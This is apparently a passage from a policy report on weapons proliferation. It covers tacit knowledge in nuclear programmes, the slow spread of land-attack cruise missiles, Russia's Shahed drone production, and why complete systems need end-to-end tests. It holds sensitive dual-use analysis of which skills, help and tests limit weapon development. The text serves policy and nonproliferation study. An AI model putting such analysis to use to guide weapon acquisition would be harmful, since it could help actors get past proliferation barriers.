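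Some of the record suggests that this unwritten knowledge is less of a barrier. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if newcomers lacked essential hands-on knowledge. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, did fail, even though it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. But its designers were deliberately trying something new, so their failure is weak evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing design. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that move faster than the Americans had.

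Tacit knowledge is also hard to distinguish from explicit knowledge that belonged to another profession. The physicists at Los Alamos lacked much of the engineering knowledge they needed, and some of it may already have been in engineers' books. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests otherwise, but they call their conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had not investigated this question.

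### Uninvention, with qualifications

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept three limits on their thesis. Later weapons developers know that the task is possible, which encourages them and shows them where to concentrate. Related skills survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional military work. And a group content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the work that states had to do. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, they say that nothing in their research rules this out.

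The remaining claim is that losing tacit knowledge would make nuclear weapons take more effort and time to rebuild. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may steady an otherwise unstable situation. After a long enough break, a state that wanted its weapons back would need years to rebuild them, and others might notice before it finished. Lasting uninvention would also require that nuclear material be controlled and that governments no longer want the weapons. Nobody has tested the central prediction, because no state has given up its weapons for two generations and then tried to rebuild them.

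They thought that part of the loss might happen by accident, since experienced designers would retire after testing ended. Linton Brooks, then head of the US agency responsible for the arsenal, later said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that those who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus". The United States still kept its arsenal, so having fewer experienced designers does not by itself disarm a country. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

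### A slower programme

Michael Aaron Dennis examined what the need for tacit knowledge means for intelligence analysts in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He writes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Dennis doubts that this lack will stop a state that makes the weapon a priority and has resources, time and a civilian nuclear industry, and he gives North Korea as an example. The delay is useful because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

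Dennis takes much of his account of the Soviet, British and Livermore programmes from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement with them adds little independent support. His examples from ordinary science add more. In the 1930s a group at Berkeley published many papers on its new particle accelerator, the cyclotron, yet other laboratories often could not build one without a former member of the group. Similarly, in the early years of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for PCR and learn to operate it.

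Skill can thus move from people into products, as it did when software took over the last seconds of a drone pilot's job. Iraq's experience differed from that of PCR users because of what the buyer still had to do. A PCR machine performs a complete, standard task, whereas Iraq bought equipment for separate parts of a project and still had to develop much of the technology and fit the results together. A terminal guidance module resembles the PCR machine as long as the buyer wants only what it was made to do, but someone who wants a whole weapon is closer to Iraq's position.

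Libya considered going further and buying the entire system. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised it everything needed to produce nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system and points out that the country would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skills. No such system seems to have reached working order.

Carrigan found that successful states hardly ever recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad in the early years. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for states that wanted the bomb, but this did not happen. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in one former Soviet weapons scientist, so there may have been individual exceptions. Still,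 the general pattern fits Sims's view that a programme needs working groups more than it needs one outstanding scientist. It also means that the barrier falls as a country educates its own people, which takes years but is something most governments can do.

### Evidence that the skills are within reach

The most serious challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument comes from the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or weapons. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, studied its development in twenty countries. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign assistance. Formerly secret US and British government studies support his conclusion.

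Kemp's evidence extends beyond the half-dozen weapons programmes in the table and includes countries that never built a bomb. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing came to exceed what the machine required. MacKenzie and Spinardi had seen no reason in principle why re-creating a skill should be easier than creating it, but Kemp's history suggests that it becomes easier in practice because the surrounding industry keeps improving. A team starting in 1985 might have had to learn just as much by trial and error as one starting in 1960, but it would have had better tools.

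Kemp studied only one machine, and a state that can enrich uranium does not yet have a weapon. His result is also consistent with each country having had to build up its own tacit knowledge, but it is much less consistent with the idea that the need for such knowledge permanently stops determined states.

The one difficulty Kemp accepts is that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. He told MIT News that their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Both are among Dennis's examples of missing skill. The explanations overlap, because an organisation that cannot manage research will also struggle to train people and keep them working together. Kemp adds that most countries with the capability have stopped short of a weapon, which he attributes to security ties, trade and international norms, so the small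 number of nuclear-armed states is poor evidence that the technology is out of reach.

The Nth Country Experiment tested design knowledge more directly. In the early 1960s US officials worried about how many more countries might acquire the bomb, and "Nth" stood for whichever came next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Livermore wanted to know whether capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone. Two men who had recently finished their doctorates began the work in spring 1964. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work lasted until spring 1967 and took about three person-years. The published conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

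To keep its own knowledge out of the result, the laboratory let the participants communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. People with no experience of weapons design produced, on paper, something that experienced designers accepted. The experiment is unusually good evidence on the narrow question of whether a basic design requires years of apprenticeship, and it counts heavily against any claim that it does.

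The Livermore experiment left out most of the work done by the wartime staff of 3,000. Nobody built the device, and the participants assumed that their imaginary country already had the material, factories and support laboratories it would need. They could also use Livermore's computers. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. According to the National Security Archive, Frank told officials that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding than to hand over blueprints.

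### Who is stopped and who is delayed

For a state with competent institutions and a lasting commitment, the record suggests that a lack of undocumented knowledge causes only delay and extra cost. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had to redo work that others had already done, and all succeeded. Kemp's evidence suggests that the delay has since shrunk, at least for the centrifuge. Effects on weapon quality are harder to establish, but they probably matter most for refined weapons, where the designers' testimony about judgement is strongest.

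A delay differs from a low chance of success at a single step, because an actor that keeps trying will eventually get past it. But it gives other events more time to end the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 10% chance of war, discovery or a change of government that stops the work. A five-year programme then has a 59% chance of being completed, and a ten-year programme 35%. Poorly run programmes are the most exposed because they take longest, and for the states running them, a delay can end up stopping the work altogether. In Iraq's case, an air raid and then a war came before the programme had acquired the skills it needed.

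There is much less evidence about groups smaller than a state. Every demonstrably successful programme was a major enterprise lasting several years, and where MacKenzie and Spinardi could find figures, the design teams ranged from several hundred people to a thousand or more. A small group could not reproduce such an organisation, and its members would have little chance to learn from colleagues in other specialities. But those programmes were building the foundations of an arsenal, so their size does not establish the minimum a cruder project would need. The Nth Country Experiment does not establish it either, because its three physicists never had to make anything.

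## Cruise missiles and the skill of making parts work together

The difficulty of making separate parts work together has also delayed weapons much simpler than nuclear ones, including cruise missiles. The history of the cruise missile is the closest precedent for cheap machine perception, because an off-the-shelf component solved a guidance problem that had helped keep the weapon out of most countries' reach.

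A cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and flies under power all the way to its target, while a ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown ball. By the late 1990s more than 70 countries owned anti-ship cruise missiles, most with ranges under 100 kilometres. Far fewer had land-attack cruise missiles, which strike chosen points on the ground and usually fly much further.

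### A forecast that came true late

Guidance was a large part of the reason. A missile that crosses hundreds of kilometres of land needs an accurate fix on its position, and the governments whose industries made suitable systems tightly controlled their export. Then satellite navigation became a commercial product. Dennis Gormley, who became a leading specialist on the spread of these weapons, assessed it in *Transfer Pathways for Cruise Missiles*, a 1998 paper for a US commission on missile threats. He estimated that it offered at least ten times the accuracy of ballistic missile guidance at half the cost or less. Christopher Bolkcom, an analyst at the US Congress's research service, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for its article *Cruise Control* that satellite navigation had probably done more than any other event to draw attention to the problem.

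Some analysts expected cruise missiles to spread soon after guidance technology became available. Carus (1992), in *Cruise Missile Proliferation in the 1990s*, called it "inevitable" that developing countries would begin to acquire land-attack cruise missiles during that decade. In 1995, Gormley also thought the threat would probably emerge by the end of the decade, but he said this depended on whether states could find people with the skills to integrate the parts. That same year, US intelligence agencies judged that hostile states would probably have such missiles for regional use by 2005.

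Few new countries had acquired land-attack cruise missiles by the end of the 1990s. Between 2004 and 2007, several countries tested one or announced a programme. The table shows the main cases and the foreign help that Gormley reported.

| Country | First test or announcement | Reported foreign help |
|---|---|---|
| China | Tested a new long-range missile in 2004 | Russian engineering |
| Taiwan | First test in 2005 | Some US technology |
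| Pakistan | First test in August 2005 | Substantial Chinese help |
| India | Tested its first before August 2005, with others announced later | Joint development with Russia, and Israeli help on later missiles |
| South Korea | Disclosed four programmes in 2006 | Sought help abroad, but Gormley names no helper |
| Iran | Several programmes by 2009 | Engineers who had gained their skills in five other countries |

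Carus's forecast was more accurate than it looks in the table, though the intelligence agencies' date was closer. He wrote about when countries would begin to acquire the missiles, and several programmes that surfaced after 2004 had started in the 1990s. French and British leaders also agreed in 1998 to sell an advanced cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates. Interest and the first purchase agreement therefore came roughly on time, but most of the missiles that developing countries built themselves came several years late.

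### Gormley's explanation

Carus's publisher described the technology as "accessible, affordable, and relatively simple to produce". Gormley (2012), in *Cruise Missiles and NATO Missile Defense*, accepts that the components had become widely available but argues that a country also needs highly skilled engineers who have done this kind of work before.

Systems engineers work out which parts are interfering with each other and what to change. Their goal, as Gormley put it in 1998, is a system that will "produce repeatable results", which is much harder than getting one to work once. He saw a distinct shortage of these engineers outside the major industrial powers. He raised the point in 1995 and again in 1998, before the wave of new programmes, so it cannot have been made up later to fit them.

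If skill is the scarce input, some kinds of foreign help should be worth more than others. In a 2009 article, Gormley ranked them from least to most valuable: drawings and blueprints, components, production equipment, and sustained, direct work by specialists in systems engineering and integration. He calls the specialists' expertise "black art" skills and says these pass between people through long face-to-face contact, much as Carrigan describes the transfer of tacit knowledge.

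Gormley's ranking fits the Soviet bomb programme, which had to redo the work even though it had a stolen description. But the ranking is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. He made it for long-range ballistic missiles, though he also argued that outside engineers had been critical to most of the new cruise missile programmes. States that receive help usually get several kinds at once, so their histories rarely show how much each kind helped.

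Governments may be able to notice the most valuable help because it requires people to travel and stay. In 1992, Russian authorities at a Moscow airport detained 36 people connected with a missile design bureau before they could leave for North Korea. A file of drawings is much easier to move unseen, but Gormley ranks it as the least valuable kind of help.

### One year or ten

How long integration takes was openly disputed. In 1997 Gormley directed a government-sponsored study of what a country such as Iraq or Iran would need to turn an anti-ship missile it already owned into a long-range land-attack missile. It estimated that the work would take six to ten years, depending on the extent and type of foreign help. In 1998 he presented the study to the missile commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former and future US defence secretary. By Gormley's account, Rumsfeld replied that the job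 would take no more than one year.

Iraq attempted such a conversion a few years later. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, found that the project officially began on 1 June 2002. The engineers planned for the work to take three to five years, and a senior manager thought a test flight was possible within three. The engineers had already spent years on a smaller improvement to the same missile, but after six months on the conversion they had little to show except a computer simulation, according to Gormley's reading of their interviews. The Survey Group's sources disagreed about whether the work had got beyond modelling.

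The Iraqi record does not establish Gormley's conclusion that even three to five years was too optimistic. Iraq reportedly cancelled the project in December 2002 because United Nations inspectors had returned, before the engineers could succeed or fail. A project planned for several years may have produced little after six months and still be on schedule. The record is stronger evidence against Rumsfeld's figure, because the engineers planned for at least three times as long.

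The estimates may differ partly because they use different endpoints. Gormley's six to ten years ran until the missiles had become part of a country's armed forces, while the Iraqi figure was for a development project, so both could be right. Iraq never completed the work, so its case cannot confirm any of the three estimates.

Gormley cites Iraq's attempts to build drones as simpler projects on which the country made only modest progress in as much as seven years. The Survey Group's account is more mixed. Iraq tried from 1995 to turn a training jet into a pilotless aircraft and gave up in 2001, reportedly after a crash. Another programme had not succeeded by the time of the invasion, and people who knew it complained that its head kept switching projects. But a third team built a small reconnaissance drone that relied heavily on imported components. In June 2002, the month the missile project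 began, the drone flew 500 kilometres under automatic control, though one source said that it never went more than 15 kilometres from its launch point. The army then ordered 36 of them.

The organisation that built the successful drone had failed with the training jet, in the same country and under the same sanctions. The drone was also a far more modest machine than the missile. The comparison suggests that the difficulty of integration depends heavily on what is being built. Engineers who could fit bought components into a small, slow aircraft had not shown that they could rework a large missile for a purpose its designers never intended.

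### Other reasons for the delay

Specialised knowledge is only one of three factors in Gormley's 2008 book *Missile Contagion*, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The others are the reasons states give for wanting the missiles and international norms. Other evidence also points to a shortage of some parts and a lack of earlier demand.

Norms against exporting cruise missiles were weak. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile exports, covered cruise missiles from the start, but its members policed them less strictly than ballistic missiles. The sale to the United Arab Emirates went ahead over American objections. The members also left cruise missiles out of the code of conduct on missiles they drafted, which was launched in 2002. These decisions came shortly before the wave and may have encouraged it. They also made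 it easier for engineers and components to cross borders, so the explanations based on weak norms and foreign skill partly overlap.

The appeal of evading missile defences explains the timing of these programmes less well. In the 2003 war, American Patriot batteries destroyed all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their targets, but US forces failed to detect or intercept any of five primitive cruise missiles. Officials elsewhere noticed, and after Pakistan's first test President Pervez Musharraf said on television that the new missile "cannot be intercepted". But if development takes six to ten years, as Gormley estimated, work on a missile that first flew in 2004 or 2005 must have begun well before the war. The war can explain why governments publicised and expanded their programmes, but it does less to explain why they started the first ones.

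Demand may have been slow to form for other reasons. Gormley notes in his 1998 paper that developing countries had little incentive to seek inaccurate cruise missiles while the Soviet Union was generously supplying ballistic missiles. A 1990s account published by the Federation of American Scientists attributes the earlier spread of anti-ship missiles largely to their perceived military usefulness. American forces repeatedly demonstrated the usefulness of land-attack missiles during the 1990s, beginning with the 1991 war against Iraq. A government that decided in 1995 to build its own and needed six to ten years would have finished between 2001 and 2005. This matches the wave quite well, but so does any other explanation in which governments started in the mid-1990s and the work was slow.

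Some of the slowness may have come from missing parts rather than a lack of skill. Steven Zaloga, a missile analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2002 that propulsion and guidance were "two big stumbling blocks" that were only then being overcome. Taiwan had US technology and a strong motive, but it still sought better engines abroad, without known success. Once guidance was solved, Taiwan's next bottleneck was partly an engine it could not buy.

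Looking at individual countries does not separate the causes either. Pakistan seems to support Gormley best. He judged that it lacked the necessary engineering skills, and it flew a missile after receiving Chinese help. But that help may have included components as well as advice. An Indian report even described a deal for China to supply all the parts for local assembly, though Gormley gives reasons to doubt it. South Korea, by contrast, built missiles that he lists as home-grown. This does not refute him, because South Korea was a rich industrial country that could train its own engineers, but it does indicate that foreign experts are only one way to get the skill.

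A fair test would compare two states with the same motives and access to parts but different access to experienced engineers. No such pair is on record. Whichever explanation is right, the history supports the narrower conclusion that few countries managed to build cruise missiles for about a decade after guidance became cheap and accurate, even though such guidance was supposed to make them easy to build.

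### How the barrier fell

States overcame the barrier in the first wave mainly by helping one another. Some recipients were given complete weapons, so they had to learn to operate them but did not have to integrate any parts. Iran, for example, gave the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah finished drones and anti-ship missiles, and one of the missiles badly damaged an Israeli vessel and killed four sailors in the 2006 war.

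Drones were spreading faster than cruise missiles. Lieutenant General Walters, a Pentagon official responsible for arms sales, told the House Government Reform Committee (2004) that participants at a recent conference had counted 425 drone systems in 39 countries. He compared the state of the field to the Wright brothers' bicycle shop. But he added that building a drone was entirely different from "operationalizing it", or making it militarily useful.

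The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a state can now start producing a long-range weapon. Since 2022 Russia has used large numbers of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that can fly more than 1,000 miles and destroys itself on its target. The drone is much simpler than a land-attack cruise missile but does part of the same job. Western officials said in November 2022 that Iran would help Russia make its own, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by CSIS (2026). *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) relays a report that an Iranian delegation visited the "empty site" of the future factory on 5 January 2023. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* records that production was under way by June. The plant had supplied about 4,500 drones by April 2024, putting it well ahead of schedule on its contract for 6,000 by September 2025.

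The Russians had learned less than the first months of that output suggest. According to The War Zone's *Our First Look Inside Russia’s Shahed-136 Attack Drone Factory*, the plant began with only Iranian components, and by August 2023 it was reassembling Iranian drones and making only the bodies itself. The workforce then gradually took over more of the process. Leaked plant documents described by the Press Herald record delays and heavy reliance on foreign electronics, but also steady progress and Russian improvements to Iran's dated manufacturing methods. NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* reports that Russia no longer needs Iran for production and might one day send better versions back to Iran.

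Iran supplied nearly everything in Gormley's ranking. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, found that Iran had handed over production information and lists of the necessary equipment as well as drones and parts. The Institute also reports (2024) that Iranian experts in Tehran trained about 100 students from the plant's technical college in the first half of 2023. This is what one would expect of a fast transfer if Gormley is right, but it cannot show that the training mattered more than the parts.

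Russia was unusually well prepared to learn drone production because it had built sophisticated cruise missiles for decades and had an aircraft industry to draw on. The fifteen months between the empty site and the 4,500th drone therefore don't show what a country without that background could do. The plant's staffing plans, which called for more than 1,000 people on each day shift, at least 70% of them students and recruits, are more informative. Once experienced engineers have settled a design and divided its production into routine jobs, most of the workers need little of the engineers' skill.

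The drone's simplicity mattered as well. Iran's designers, like the low-skill firms in Kremer's model, chose a simpler product, a slow aircraft they could make cheaply and in large numbers. Cheap satellite guidance had been available for two decades, but it needed a vehicle that many factories could build. Such drones can still do great damage. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research centre, describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 that destroyed at least five US refuelling aircraft in Saudi Arabia and set fire to a fuel depot at Dubai's airport.

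### Modules that arrive already integrated

A satellite receiver of the 1990s supplied only a position. Engineers still had to connect it to everything that used the position, and Gormley thought few people had the skill to do this. A modern terminal guidance module contains more of the finished system. Its maker has already combined the camera processing, tracking software and steering commands, and in Ukraine has usually tested the result on real drones.

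The module would count as a component in Gormley's ranking, near the bottom. That is too low, because the manufacturer has already done work that a buyer once needed experienced engineers to do. This can reduce the number of possible conflicts between parts. Six separate parts form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and the parts in any pair may interfere with each other. If a manufacturer sells three of the six as one working unit, the buyer has four items and only six pairs. But some pairs cause more trouble than others, and the hardest may be among the six that remain.

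The vehicle has also become easier to obtain. A state that bought satellite receivers in 1995 still had to develop a missile to put them in, whereas drones with working autopilots are now ordinary consumer goods. The cruise missile precedent therefore probably overstates how long integration will hold back an organised group using small, short-range drones. It is a better guide for vehicles that are still difficult to build, because a group that buys a module must still develop the vehicle.

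Like the PCR machine, a module does only the job its maker designed it for. The Iraqi engineers started with a complete, working missile, and their difficulties began when they wanted it to do something else. Similarly, the more a buyer's drone differs from the one a module was designed for, the more of the systems engineering the buyer has to do.

Even a well-integrated weapon depends on people who keep learning from its failures. Gormley attributes the performance of the American Tomahawk, the best-known land-attack cruise missile, to engineers who have analysed almost every flight since the 1970s, successful or not. Ukrainian module makers learn in a similar way from the front-line units that use their products. An outsider who obtained a module would benefit from that experience but would have no engineers at the front to explain why it had stopped working.

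## Why whole systems must be tested

Engineers normally run an end-to-end test to find out whether parts that passed their makers' tests also work together. This is a trial of the complete system under conditions close to real use. Such trials are a barrier to weapons misuse because they are slow and expensive, and the largest ones attract attention. Simulation and AI would remove that barrier if they made the trials unnecessary.

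### What tests of the parts leave out

End-to-end tests would add little if parts failed independently and the whole system worked whenever every part did. The system's reliability, R, would then be the product of the parts' reliabilities. The chance that every part passes all 20 of its own tests would be R²⁰, the same as the chance that the complete system passes 20 tests. Both results would be equally good evidence, so builders could test only the parts, on a bench.

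Real systems rarely behave as tests of their parts would predict. If parts that work perfectly alone interfere with each other in half of all runs, the machine fails half the time, and testing each part separately will never show it. Conditions in use can also differ from those in testing, as they did for Challenger's O-rings. A builder who misunderstands how a part will be loaded or heated is likely to repeat that mistake when designing the part's test, so the part passes.

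Fusion research provides a well-documented case of such a mistake. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it ignites. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the best computer models available to the planners suggested ignition was feasible. Years of experiments had not produced it by 2016. Better instruments and fuller simulations helped explain why: small flaws and engineering features distorted the capsule far more than anyone had realized. Even a supporting membrane hundreds of times thinner than a human hair made a substantial difference. The facility later achieved ignition, but only after experiments on the complete system had revealed what the models lacked.

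### How little a few successes prove

A system with reliability R passes n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of R as compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, if it would produce a record this good at least 5% of the time. The lowest such value is

R = 0.05^(1/n)

With three successes in three trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 37%. A system that succeeds 37% of the time would still pass all three trials in about one in twenty such tests.

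| Trials, all successful | Lowest compatible reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The 37% is a lower limit, not a best guess. A system that is 90% reliable passes three trials in a row 73% of the time, and experience with similar systems may make 90% more believable. The formula also assumes that the design stays the same, but engineers fix the faults they find during development, so early failures are weaker evidence of how reliable the final version is.

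Early long-range missiles became more reliable through repeated flights. According to *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* (2019), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, nine early American and Soviet missiles failed more often than they succeeded in their first ten launches. In the next ten, the success rate rose to 74%. Consistent improvement began after about 16 flights on average. Even engineers in the world's best-funded missile programmes needed many complete flights to find out what was wrong.

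### The 1998 forecast and North Korea's record

The US missile commission that Donald Rumsfeld led, often called the Rumsfeld Commission, forecast in its *Executive Summary* (1998) that some states could first fly an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within about five years of deciding to do so. The forecast applied to states with an industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, and assumed the foreign help then available. The commission expected early models to fall short of American reliability standards, but thought these states would not need to meet them.

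Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the launch made the forecast look right. The table shows the main launches of new long-range designs up to the end of 2017, as 38 North and Gormley describe them.

| Date | What North Korea launched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A three-stage rocket with a small satellite | Failed to reach orbit |
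| 2006 to 2016 | A larger space rocket, five times | Three failures, then two that reached orbit with faulty satellites |
| 2016 | The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, up to eight times | All but one failed |
| 2017 | The Hwasong-12, another intermediate-range missile, six times | Three failures, then three apparent successes |
| 2017 | Two types of ICBM, three flights in all | Three apparent successes |

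The first ICBM flight came 19 years after the forecast. In 2003, Thielmann's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* called the report "spectacularly wrong" because no emerging missile state had flown a missile with even half an ICBM's range. That verdict is a little too harsh. The commission counted its five years from a decision whose date outsiders do not know, and North Korea suspended long-range launches for much of the period while it negotiated with the United States. The forecast also assumed plentiful foreign help, and Gormley argues that the most valuable kind, direct work by experienced engineers, probably became much scarcer after the early 1990s.

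Thielmann's other criticism has held up better. After the commission reported, US intelligence agencies began to date a new missile threat from the first flight test, rather than from when the missile was ready for military use. Thielmann asked whether a state would trust a missile after a single success, or even before one. The commission had itself moved quickly from a first flight to the ability to "inflict major destruction", expecting both within about five years of a decision.

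Wertz and Lewis report in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (2013, updated by Lewis in 2024) that North Korea seems to have put the Musudan missile into service without flying it first. When the flights began in 2016, nearly all of them failed. Some analysts think North Korea was willing to rely on ground tests and computer simulations for such missiles. If so, those methods had missed serious faults for years. The missile's unusual design probably made it harder to get right.

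Repeated flights seem to have helped the next family of missiles. The Hwasong-12 failed three times before it worked, and the ICBMs that flew later in 2017 used the same type of engine. The ICBMs' three successes therefore built on lessons from a closely related missile, which is a reason to think they were more reliable than the 37% limit suggests. But outside experts disagree about how much North Korea learned for itself. One analyst thought it had probably imported the engine from an established missile power, while a US official said it could make its own. If the engine was imported, another state had already done part of the testing.

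The three flights also left some things untested. They followed much steeper paths than a missile fired at a distant country would, and 38 North considered it impossible to tell from public information whether the missiles had performed as designed. North Korea flew more ICBMs in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea Crisis* still notes that the country has not shown that a warhead would survive its return through the atmosphere. Wertz and Lewis reply that every country that has developed an ICBM has also managed this step. The lack of a demonstration leaves doubt about the weapon but is not evidence that it would fail. In April 2026 a US defence official told Congress that North Korea's nuclear forces were "increasingly capable" of targeting the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*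 (2026).

North Korea's older missiles became more reliable over a long record of use. Cotton's *Understanding North Korea's Missile Tests* counts 33 launches of Scuds and related medium-range missiles between Kim Jong Un's accession and early 2017, with only two known failures. Under his grandfather, when engineers were still developing these designs, at least a third of launches ended in catastrophic failure. Engineers also had to learn from the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, which produced a very small explosion, unlike the successful first tests of earlier nuclear programmes. North Korea said that a second test in 2009 had helped to solve the problems.

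### How the United States stopped testing

The United States has maintained nuclear weapons for more than three decades without exploding one, which is the best evidence that computation can replace tests of a complete weapon. But it started with an exceptional record of 1,054 nuclear tests, by its own count, carried out between 1945 and 1992, when it began a moratorium.

Scientists at the weapons laboratories then divided a weapon's operation into steps. According to the Department of Energy (2017), they studied each step with experiments and computer models, then combined the steps in large simulations of the whole sequence. Planners expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing it replaced. They needed computers 10,000 times as fast as the best machines of 1993.

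When a system is split into steps, a simulation of the whole can be wrong even if each step looks right, because the steps interact. The laboratories check for this by simulating old tests and comparing the results with what instruments recorded. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, explains that scientists once had to adjust their programs separately for different tests, even those of closely related designs. The same simulation can now match broad categories of weapons, often with little adjustment, though no single approach yet reproduces the entire record.

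Old tests have also exposed errors in the models. From the 1960s, when scientists simulated past explosions, some of the energy seemed to disappear, which would violate a basic law of physics. Explaining this took decades and required new theory, better simulations and further experiments. Without measurements from real explosions, the scientists would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

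Miller therefore considers the approach valid only as long as changes to a weapon stay close to designs the country has already tested and leave a sufficient margin against failure. He helped plan the programme, so he is partly judging his own work, but its critics would welcome this concession. One of them, Mark Schneider, compares the policy to putting new aircraft into service without flying them. That comparison would be fair for a new kind of weapon, but Miller likens the weapons the programme has produced so far to a refurbished 1980s car.

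His account also complicates the case for testing. Even before 1992, the United States never tested nuclear weapons often enough to measure their reliability statistically. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) gives an average of six explosions for each new American design and up to 22 for a French one. Six successes in a row would establish a reliability of only 61%, and these tests were not repeated trials of one finished weapon. They mainly helped correct the designers' understanding. The designers then used their judgement, much of it tacit, to decide how far a result applied to weapons they had not tested.

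A state that has never tested a nuclear weapon could buy fast computers and still have no test results to check its simulations against. This is one reason experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) opposed a return to American testing. Other countries would probably follow and could then catch up in nuclear knowledge.

### Whether simulation and AI can replace the test

In other fields, too, simulation works best close to what engineers have already tried. Miller observes that almost all modern aeroplanes fly as designed the first time. Aircraft designers can draw on more than a century of flights, and their success is strong evidence that good models can remove most of the trial and error from a mature technology, though manufacturers still test every new type extensively. By contrast, nobody had produced fusion ignition in a laboratory before the National Ignition Facility, and the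 models there were too optimistic.

Engineers at Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, combine the two methods in their work on a safer truck for transporting nuclear weapons. In the second of two full-scale crash tests, they drove a prototype carrying mock weapons into a barrier. Lee (2026) reports in *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* that the engineers will use the data to simulate many other kinds of crash. The simulation will replace many tests that would be impractical to run, but they still need real crashes to check that it is accurate.

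AI can increase these savings by helping engineers write simulations, run more variations and find mistakes before they build anything. AI trained on past results can also quickly make predictions about similar designs. But it learns how parts interact from records of those interactions, or from physical models that may omit them, so its predictions are least reliable for new combinations of parts. None of the cases above involved today's AI, and better AI may make reliable predictions for a wider range of designs. The evidence so far supports expecting fewer failed trials and a shorter path to a working system, but not expecting engineers to trust an unfamiliar system that nobody has run.

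How much simulation saves also depends on the cost of a real test. A space agency may lose years of work when a rocket fails, so good simulation is very valuable to it. A company that makes small camera drones can fly its product every day, and armies at war learn from daily use. Simulation saves them less because they can already afford to test. The need for end-to-end tests has therefore always been a smaller barrier for cheap vehicles than for long-range missiles.

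### Tests as a warning

Tests also give other people time to react. North Korea's 1998 launch failed, but it caused an international outcry and led to talks and a moratorium on long-range launches that lasted until 2006. It also strengthened support for missile defence in the United States, where the Senate voted 97 to 3 the following March to deploy a national system as soon as the technology allowed. Governments invest in getting such warnings. In September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

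A state can avoid giving this warning by not testing, but it then has less reason to trust its weapon. The Rumsfeld Commission pointed to the Nodong, a medium-range missile that North Korea had reportedly flown only once, in 1993, and had put into service long before the US government realised. A lack of tests is therefore weak evidence that a state has no weapon, and better evidence that it doesn't know how well any weapon it has works. That uncertainty may matter less to a state that mainly wants to frighten its enemies than to one that expects to use the weapon.

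Warning also depends on the type of weapon. Gormley writes that tests of land-attack cruise missiles are much harder to detect than those of ballistic missiles, which is one reason analysts in the 1990s expected the cruise missile threat to come as a surprise. In August 2005 India and Pakistan reached a tentative agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Pakistan had wanted to include cruise missiles, but India, then the only one of the two to have tested any, refused. Barely a week later Pakistan launched its first cruise missile. By the following April India was interested in adding cruise missiles to the agreement, but it still excluded them when Gormley wrote in 2009.

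## Organisation and secrecy in biological weapons programmes

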